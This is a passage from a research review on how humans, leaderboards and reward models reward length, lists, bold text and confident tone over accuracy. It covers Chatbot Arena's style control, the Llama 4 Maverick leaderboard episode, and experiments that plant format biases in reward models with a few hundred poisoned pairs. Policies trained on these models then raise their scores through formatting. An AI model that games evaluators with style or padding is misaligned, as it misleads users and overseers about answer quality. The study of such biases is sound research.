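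The associations fit the lens model but are small. When the researchers combined all 12 features to predict other participants' perceptions, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, so the features did not capture most of what made an answer seem helpful or factual. The participants' inferences were not necessarily mistaken. The survey item reads "factual and informative", and a longer answer with the same density of facts contains more facts. PRISM has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whether participants relied too much on length.

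The model also helps explain why people rarely say they chose an answer for its form. When participants rated how much each attribute had influenced them, their reasons closely followed their perceptions (0.55) and hardly followed the measured features at all (0.03 or less once the regression included perceptions). A person who infers helpfulness from a list will report choosing the answer because it was helpful. That describes the inference accurately, but a developer can't learn from it that the list played a part.

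Lists could have a further advantage because they are easy to read. Psychologists call the ease of taking in a message processing fluency, and research shows that it can improve impressions of quality regardless of substance. Short items separated by white space are easy to scan, so a reader might mistake a list's readability for good advice. Chen and colleagues cite this research as background but did not measure ease of reading. Other findings are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this idea. Participants rated longer answers higher, even though they take more effort to read. In an experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, answers written in long words and technical terms also received slightly higher quality scores.

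### Stated priorities and requests for shorter answers

Raters' relative priorities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to matching features of the text. Chen and colleagues tested seven pairings, including whether people who cared more about safety gave more weight to caution markers and whether those who cared more about factuality gave more weight to numbers and names. An increase of one standard deviation in an attribute's relative importance changed the weight on the matching feature by an average of 0.09 rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Relative priorities did not predict the weights on length, lists or refusal language either.

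The one exception was that the original slider scores, used instead of each person's relative priorities, helped predict the weight on length. This was mainly because participants who wanted answers to reflect their values rewarded length less, a pattern the researchers had not expected.

Chen and colleagues built a profile of each model from other participants' perceptions of its answers. People who prioritized an attribute on the sliders gave relatively higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. When the researchers mismatched attributes and profiles, the average effect fell to −0.06. Someone who valued safety thus tended to favour models that other people found safe, but not answers with more safety vocabulary. The lens model would predict this if people's priorities concern the qualities they infer. Another possible explanation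 is that the profiles are better measurements than word counts because they average many people's perceptions.

Participants' requests about length were a better guide than the sliders to how much length affected their ratings. In written feedback, 7% of participants asked at least once for something shorter and 24% for something longer or more detailed. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight. The estimated effect of asking in all of those conversations, rather than none, is a drop of 6.16 points, which is more than the average weight of 5.56. The association was weaker but still clear when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it does not depend on complaints made after the ratings.

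The researchers identified these requests with word-matching rules, which missed about four in five of the requests an independent coder found. About a quarter of the requests the rules flagged were false alarms. People's requests also partly reflect the answers they received. The evidence on lists is too uncertain to tell whether people who mentioned formatting cared more about it.

The requests also did little to predict individual choices. A model of the average participant ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly, and adding the requests improved its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the average participant, which used no personal information, was 1.11 percentage points more accurate than the first.

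### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes an answer seem more accurate. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and gave them hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive in some answers and "cautious, defensive and uncertain" in others. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

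| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as wrong | Answers the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five conditions, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be explained by chance.

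The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, but the table excludes refusals, so a dislike of refusals can't explain its figures. However, "defensive" wording differs from an honest statement of doubt, so the experiment can't show how annotators would treat a single "I'm not entirely sure" in an otherwise normal answer.

Crowdworkers may have treated confidence as a cue to accuracy, as the lens model suggests. Or they may have formed a poor first impression of the cautious answers and then found fault with everything about them. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation by sometimes showing annotators an answer to a different prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less true. Annotators marked these answers as less factual too, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request.

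Annotators' scores for overall quality also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). This figure probably overstates the reward for confidence, because annotators rated assertiveness by how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is good.

### Short and right against long and wrong

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested accuracy against length. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and severity of factual errors, and the quality of the English, and they edited the answers by hand where necessary. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

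Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of the same pairs. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system that uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Answer | Crowdworkers' Elo rating | Experts' Elo rating |
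|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from crowdworkers by 121 points, while adding several major errors to a long answer lowered it by only 66. Experts penalized brevity about as much (133 points) but errors four times as heavily (270 points). The ratings imply that crowdworkers would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one about 58% of the time, whereas experts would prefer the short correct one about 69% of the time. The experts' ratings are less precise because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

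Wu and Aji's second experiment suggests that the crowdworkers missed the errors, rather than noticing them and caring more about detail. Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, so that workers could mark an answer down for its errors while still rewarding its detail. On accuracy, crowdworkers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. Separate questions can't correct a bias towards long answers if annotators don't notice the errors in those answers.

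### How much annotators read

People who miss obvious errors may not have read the whole answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The text was blurry except around the mouse cursor, so the cursor's path showed which words each person had read and for how long.

Readers seldom skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one, although the rejected answers were slightly shorter. People often seem to form a judgement partway through and stop reading the answer they like less. They were also more likely to return to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, perhaps to confirm their decision.

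These habits would favor cues that a reader notices early, such as a confident opening or a visible list. But de Langis and colleagues did not test formatting, and the blurred text may have made layout less noticeable than usual. Skipping words did not make annotators less likely to agree. Those who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had read 57%. Reading a strange claim also does not guarantee that an annotator will reject it. One person lingered over the statement that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and still chose the answer that contained it.

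*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but does not test this. The other studies offer only indirect evidence. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median earnings were above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. This suggests that paying per item discourages careful checking, even without a deadline.

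Wu and Aji made their crowdworkers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and the preference for long, wrong answers persisted. But 20 seconds is too short to read two 100-word answers carefully. In the mouse-tracking study, annotators who disagreed had read more slowly than those who agreed, probably because difficult pairs take longer to read and cause more disagreement. None of these studies varied how much time annotators had, so the effect of time pressure on preferences for form remains unknown.

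### Ratings without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether a rating always reflects a preference. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when someone gives it without holding any real opinion, often to be cooperative. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a preference that would produce all three scores.

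The researchers found 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Since they selected only inconsistent ratings, these numbers can't show how common either type is.

Their wider estimates are also inconclusive. Scores were inconsistent for 20% of 683 similar pairs in one table, but for 55% of about 44,000 pairs in an appendix check. Pairing up the answers within each PRISM conversation would produce roughly 44,000 pairs, so the larger set may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt, which people should be expected to rate differently.

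Non-attitudes can't by themselves explain a preference for long answers or lists. They produce random ratings, which are as likely to favour the short answer as the long one and so would reduce the average weight on length. Constructed preferences are a better candidate, because a visible feature can influence many people's judgements in the same direction. In a separate dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an almost identical request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether lists or warm wording have similar effects.

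One of the constructed preferences involves a noncommittal answer. When asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, a language model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character required looking carefully at their actions. The same participant rated this answer 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which interpretation came to mind.

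## How Chatbot Arena adjusts its rankings for formatting and tone

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by its visitors' votes. If voters favour long or heavily formatted answers, a developer can raise a model's rank by changing only the style of its answers. Since August 2024, the site's operators have tried to separate this advantage from the rest of a model's performance. They use a method called style control, which adds measurements of length and formatting to the regression that turns votes into scores.

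### From votes to scores

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Here each score belongs to a language model, not to a single answer:

P(model A beats model B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

β is a model's strength, and a logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can place two models that have never met on one scale, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The published scores use the Elo scale.

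Arena excludes some votes before it runs the regression. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists filters for frequently repeated prompts, prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, and users with anomalous voting patterns. Each score also has a confidence interval, which Arena uses to report a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

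### Adding length and formatting

The research group that created Chatbot Arena introduced style control in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. The new regression adds four terms to the old one:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold)

Length is a count of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other three terms count list items, headers and bold elements. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

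(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

A 520-token answer therefore counts as barely longer than a 500-token one (a value of 0.02), while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. Oddly, the formula gives a value of 1 both for one list item against none and for 40 items against none.

LMSYS then normalises these values to make the coefficients comparable. The usual way to do this is to express each value in standard deviations. The estimated coefficients depend on which features are in the regression:

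| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

An invented battle shows how the adjustment works. Answer A has 600 tokens, 12 list items, three headers and nine bold phrases. Answer B has 200 tokens, four list items, one header and three bold phrases. A has three times as much of everything, so all four values are 0.5. Suppose that one standard deviation is 0.25 for length and 0.5 for each kind of formatting, and that the averages are zero. A is then two standard deviations ahead on length and one ahead on each of the others, and its advantage from style is

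0.249 × 2 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.572

If the two models are equally strong, A wins about 64% of battles like this one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry regression would therefore give A's model a lead of about 100 points. With style control, the four new terms account for the whole lead, so the two scores stay level. If A's model won 75% of these battles, style control would shrink its lead from about 191 points to about 91. Length contributes 0.498 of the 0.572, and formatting contributes very little.

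### Which models moved

Style control changed the order considerably below the top few places. These are overall ranks from August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
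| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small models, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o mini from fourth to 11th. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model ranked sixth overall with and without the full adjustment, and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

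Scores in the middle of the table were close together, so a modest change in score could move a model several places. Even so, formatting mattered more than its coefficients suggest. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone.

### Why the list coefficient is small

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length joins the regression. Answers with more list items tend to be longer, so a regression without length attributes some of the advantage of long answers to their lists. In a linear regression, the two coefficients would have an exact relationship:

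coefficient without length = coefficient with length + (length coefficient × extra length that accompanies lists)

In a logistic regression this is only approximate. The figures give 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32. An answer with one standard deviation more list content than its rival therefore tends to be about a third of a standard deviation longer, even when headers and bold text are equal. The 0.031 measures only what lists add when answers have the same length and other formatting. A voter who likes a list partly because it covers more material contributes mostly to the length coefficient.

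The models' estimated strengths also include some of the effect. If a model uses lists in nearly every answer, any advantage this brings is hard to separate from its general strength. The list coefficient therefore depends mainly on battles in which models used more or fewer lists than they usually do.

For these reasons, the list coefficient of 0.031 doesn't contradict the 19-point gain for Markdown that Movva and colleagues found in Arena votes. The two figures also use different units. With a coefficient of 0.031, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on lists has a 50.8% chance of winning instead of 50%. A win-rate change compares having more of a feature with having less, which doubles the gap to about 1.5 points. Adding the coefficients for headers and bold text raises it to 3.7 points, still far below 19.

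The rest of the difference probably comes from what each regression controls for. Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for which models wrote the answers. If stronger models also used more Markdown, the 19 points would include some of their general advantage, which style control would instead attribute to the models. The two analyses also used different selections of prompts.

### Emojis and tone

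In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. They counted emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, encouraging or cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, "neutral" meant calm and factual, "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant angry or sarcastic.

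| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but the difference shrank when the regression controlled for length and formatting. Some of the apparent reward for warmth was therefore due to cheerful answers being longer and more heavily formatted. Emojis made almost no difference with or without these controls. The scaling of the tone labels is unclear, so it is safer to compare their coefficients with one another than with the coefficient for length.

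The raw win rates show larger differences. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures also reflect every other difference between the answers, such as their length and the strength of the models that wrote them.

Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating negative ones in 65% of battles and neutral ones in 54%. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that users sometimes asked for such answers, with prompts such as "Roast me". The penalty for negative answers is harder to interpret, because "mildly critical" could describe a rude reply or a useful objection to a bad plan. None of the features measures hedging, so a calm answer would count as neutral whether or not it was full of doubts.

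### Llama 4 Maverick

When the researchers adjusted for length, formatting, tone and emojis together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose. These changes may therefore not be due to tone alone.

The experimental Maverick was already controversial because it was not the same as the model that Meta released for download. Meta had entered it on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena, as the site's operators then called themselves, described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed their policies.

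A rough comparison puts the experimental version of Maverick about 100 places above the downloadable one. In an example ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a release of the site's ranking code, the experimental version scored 1067, between an early version of Grok-3 (1071) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1061). On the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) for 22 November, those two neighbours ranked 158th and 161st out of 427 models, and the downloadable Maverick ranked 260th. The gap is only an indication, because the two rankings draw on different votes and may use different controls. It also doesn't isolate the effect of tone, since the two versions may have differed in other abilities.

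### Style control on the leaderboard in 2026

Style control remains part of the leaderboard. A dataset that Arena released in 2026 contains rankings for text, vision, search and documents, each with and without style control. It has no separate rankings with sentiment control, although Chen, Chiang and colleagues had planned to add it to every category.

For text, the style-controlled ranking appears to be the default, with the uncontrolled ranking kept as a separate view. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry, which has no style control, the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena would not have needed to make this change if the uncontrolled ranking had been the general default. In the Hugging Face thread *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that the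 style-controlled data lacked a model in the website's top ten. Someone who replied treated the mismatch as an error and reported a manual update.

Arena has since applied the same method to biases unrelated to wording. From March 2026, it converted 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns also had an advantage. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

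### When style is part of the quality

Style control removes any advantage associated with length and formatting, even if it is deserved. Lists are sometimes useful, and a longer answer may cover a case that the other one missed. If voters prefer such answers because they are better, the regression still attributes part of their success to style rather than to the model.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that an unobserved confounder, something that affects both style and quality, could distort the result. Its example is a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be correct, so a vote for correctness looks like a vote for length. Including each model's strength in the regression helps when strong models write more than weak ones, but not here, because the same model can write a long, correct answer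 to one question and a short, wrong answer to the next.

The adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of style. Until 2025 it did not account for tone, so it did not correct for votes that a model gained by being cheerful. It also applies the same list coefficient to every prompt, whether or not a list suits the prompt. Arena found a difference between search and chat, which suggests that a single coefficient may not suit all of its leaderboards.

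Publishing both rankings is reasonable because they serve different purposes. The uncontrolled ranking estimates which model's answers people prefer as written, which matters to someone choosing a chatbot. The controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if the models wrote at similar length with similar formatting, and it gives developers less reason to pad their answers. Neither ranking is an unbiased measure of quality. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown, which would address the confounding more directly than further controls.

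### Similar controls at Scale AI

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) collects votes during ordinary use of a chat application, which occasionally shows a user two unlabeled answers, one from the model they are already talking to and one from another model. Users can choose either answer or mark both as good or both as bad. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression with added terms for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time.

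Length had a strong association with votes here too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for each feature separately produced different rankings:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
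| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the Markdown control, partly because it doesn't always format its answers when developers use it through its API, and Scale AI showed users that output unchanged. Correcting for this seems fairer than correcting for a deliberate choice of style, since people using o3 elsewhere might see better-formatted answers.

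Loading time illustrates the problem of confounding. Votes favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, which would make loading time another visible cue of the kind the lens model describes. But slow models often do spend longer reasoning, and on difficult prompts the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones. Controlling for loading time may therefore penalise some thinking models for producing better answers. Scale AI also warns that unobserved confounders could explain its results for style.

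### Rankings for individual users

An aggregate ranking can also hide differences between voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used Arena votes from 2023, before style control existed, to rank models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They then measured the correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, counting only models the user had judged. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

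With Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation between individual users' rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. With Elo scores, which change a little after each vote, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer.

Each user cast too few votes to support such a strong conclusion. These users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and the study covered 20 models, so a typical model would have appeared in only about six of a user's battles. Even people with identical tastes would produce very different rankings from so few votes. The researchers tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but not whether they were lower than chance would produce among users with identical tastes. The large gap between the two scoring methods, which used the same votes,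 is another sign that the individual rankings are unstable.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo scores and 12% less for Bradley–Terry scores than predictions that assumed everyone had average preferences. The test included only 18 users, and the researchers chose their prediction models by performance on those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

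Community Alignment's annotators disagreed about lists, which is better evidence that individuals differ on formatting. Style control uses the same list coefficient for everyone, so it corrects in the wrong direction for voters who prefer paragraphs, marking down models for lists that those voters had already counted against them.

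## How reward models react when only the formatting changes

Arena's regression has to separate formatting from factors that accompany it, such as length and the abilities of the models that use it. Matched pairs that differ only in formatting test its effect more directly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to test six features in *From Lists to Emojis*, the first broad study of format bias beyond length. They then introduced such biases into reward models and traced the effects on the answers of trained chat models.

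### Removing one pattern at a time

The six patterns are bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are five countries". Seven small open models answered prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each pattern, the researchers selected answers that contained it and paired each one with a copy that had the pattern removed, which gave them 200 pairs.

Bold formatting is easy to remove because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place, but removing a list may require new sentences. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers handled this. They also edited in one direction only, so stray changes don't cancel out as they do in the double rewrite of Reber and colleagues. In one of the paper's own examples, a model is asked what the last word at the end of the world will be and suggests that a scientist will say "Oops". The version with a numbered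 list leaves out the scientist. Even so, GPT-4 preferred the list version to a rival answer that it had ranked above the original.

The win rate is the share of pairs in which a model favours the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. A model with no preference would average 50%, but with 200 pairs, chance alone could produce a win rate anywhere from about 43% to 57%.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
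|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

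The first three models compare two answers directly. ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias give each answer its own score, and Zephyr is a chat model whose own probabilities serve as the reward. Two of the figures for lists are uncertain because a more detailed table in the paper implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

Six of the seven models clearly favoured bold text, but their preferences varied on most of the other patterns. Win rates for emojis ranged from 15% to 97.25%. An affirmative opening, the closest of the six patterns to warmth, made a response more likely to win with GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic and less likely with ArmoRM, OffsetBias and Zephyr.

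A win rate measures how consistently a model favours a pattern, not how strongly. GPT-4 Turbo rated 53% of the list pairs as ties and chose the list in about 95% of the rest. Numerical scores almost never tie, so FsfairX's 68.5% win rate may include many pairs with nearly identical scores. A win rate, like a reward model's accuracy, is therefore a poor guide to how much training will strengthen a habit.

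The training data explain some of these differences. In the data behind FsfairX, bold text, lists, links and affirmative openings were more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, while emojis and exclamation marks were less common. FsfairX's preferences run in the same direction for all six, but their strength is harder to predict from the data. Bold text and lists were each about 1.4 times as common in chosen answers, yet the win rates are 95.5% for bold text and 68.5% for lists. Zephyr's preferences often run in the opposite direction to its training data. For example, it prefers exclamation marks, which were slightly less common in chosen answers (22.5%) than in rejected ones (24.0%), although Zhang and colleagues describe this preference as consistent with the training data.

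OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. The extra training weakened its preference for bold text but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. They kept 71,600 pairs with clearly different scores and deleted the examples that contained the patterns. They added a small number of matched pairs in which the chosen answer had a pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a new reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

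| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold, after planting bold pairs | Win rate for lists, after planting list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The planted data, at 0.7%, amount to at most about 500 pairs. A fifth of that number produced most of the effect for lists, whereas the preference for bold grew slowly at first and then jumped. A reward model trained on both kinds of planted pair favoured bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time.

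So few planted pairs are probably enough because the two answers in each differ only in the pattern, so the reward model can reduce its loss only by scoring that pattern. Ordinary answers differ in many ways, and the model can reduce its loss by learning any of them. The researchers had also removed the formatted answers that might have provided counterexamples. They made the test pairs in the same way as the planted ones, so any side effects of removing a pattern would have helped the reward model recognise the plain version. The experiment shows how readily a reward model can learn a format preference, but biased pairs that make up 0.7% of an ordinary dataset might have much less effect.

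Ordinary training data can create a stronger preference for formatting than data with deliberately planted biased examples. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback with the formatted answers left in scored the bold version higher in 89% of pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%.

### What the trained models wrote

A reward model's format preference matters most if it changes what chat models write. Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect with four methods that use the reward model's scores in different ways.

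Best-of-n selection involves no training. A model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B that already favoured lists and bold text, and the reward model that had learned both planted biases. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

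These increases are modest for a choice among 256 answers. If every answer to every prompt had a 57% chance of containing a list, nearly every set of 256 would include one, and a reward model that scored lists above all other answers would almost always select one. Either the reward model often gave more weight to other qualities, or the chat model used lists consistently on some prompts and hardly ever on others.

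The other three methods change the policy. In offline DPO (direct preference optimization), the policy generates five answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Online or iterative DPO repeats this in rounds, using the newly trained policy to generate the next round's answers. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reward model scores new answers throughout training, and these scores guide many small adjustments to the policy.

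For this comparison, the researchers started from an earlier version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. All three methods used the same 60,000 prompts and the reward model with both planted biases.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
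| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Under iterative DPO, the share of answers with bold text rose from almost zero to more than a quarter. The odds of bold text increased about 99-fold and the odds of lists about 3.4-fold, although the reward model's win rates for the two were similar. The two patterns evidently differed greatly in how much they raised the reward, which the win rates don't show.

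Iterative DPO raised the rates further than offline DPO did. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy used the patterns about as often as the offline policy did after 60,000. Each round starts from a policy that writes more formatted answers, so the reward model has more of them to choose from. After every round, the researchers also began measuring drift from the latest policy instead of the starting model, which reset the drift penalty to zero. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a bonus that multiplies the odds of a list by five in one round multiplies them by 125 in three.

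The rise in win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is hard to interpret because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4, also favours these patterns. In the AlpacaEval data the researchers examined, 42.8% of the answers GPT-4 preferred had bold text, compared with 16.8% of those it rejected.

Formatting can increase even without a planted bias. In the best-of-n and offline DPO experiments on the more formatted Llama model, lists and bold text became more common even with the reward model trained on filtered data. That reward model showed almost no preference for lists on matched pairs, so it may have given higher scores to longer or more thorough answers, which also tended to contain lists. Two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, without planted pairs, used lists in 49% and 57% of answers. One of them used bold text in 41.5%, more than any of the deliberately biased policies. The online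 comparison includes no run with an unbiased reward model, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the planted pairs.

### Why formatting changes more easily than content

Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can raise its score more easily by changing format than by improving content. The training objective described earlier may explain why, because it penalizes answers less if the starting model already gives them often. If a model uses lists 27% of the time, using them every time produces a divergence of log(1/0.27), or about 1.3. If it solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, solving it every time produces a divergence of log(1,000), or about 6.9. A reward model would have to score the correct solution far higher to produce the same change.

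Sampling adds to the difference. If a policy generates five answers to a prompt, several will probably differ in formatting, but perhaps none will contain the correct solution, which leaves no pair to learn it from. Formatting habits also carry over between prompts. Bolding key phrases works on questions about both cooking and tax, so thousands of pairs can reinforce it, whereas knowing the right tax rule helps with only a few.

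The scores in the table fit this explanation. Bold text became dozens of times more common under iterative DPO, but accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than four points and scores on harder math and programming tests hardly changed.

### Filtering and a second score

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to stop a reward model from learning these preferences. The first was to delete every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the data.

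The second was to train a reward model with two heads, which are separate final layers that each output a score. One score is for quality and the other for format, and the sum of the two has to predict which answer the data label as chosen. An additional loss discourages the quality score from tracking the format and encourages the format score to do so:

|correlation(quality score, pattern count)| − correlation(format score, pattern count)

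The pattern count is the number of list items or bold words in an answer. After training, developers discard the format score and use only the quality score. The paper has them keep the format score instead, presumably by mistake. An earlier method, ODIN, used the same design to reduce length bias.

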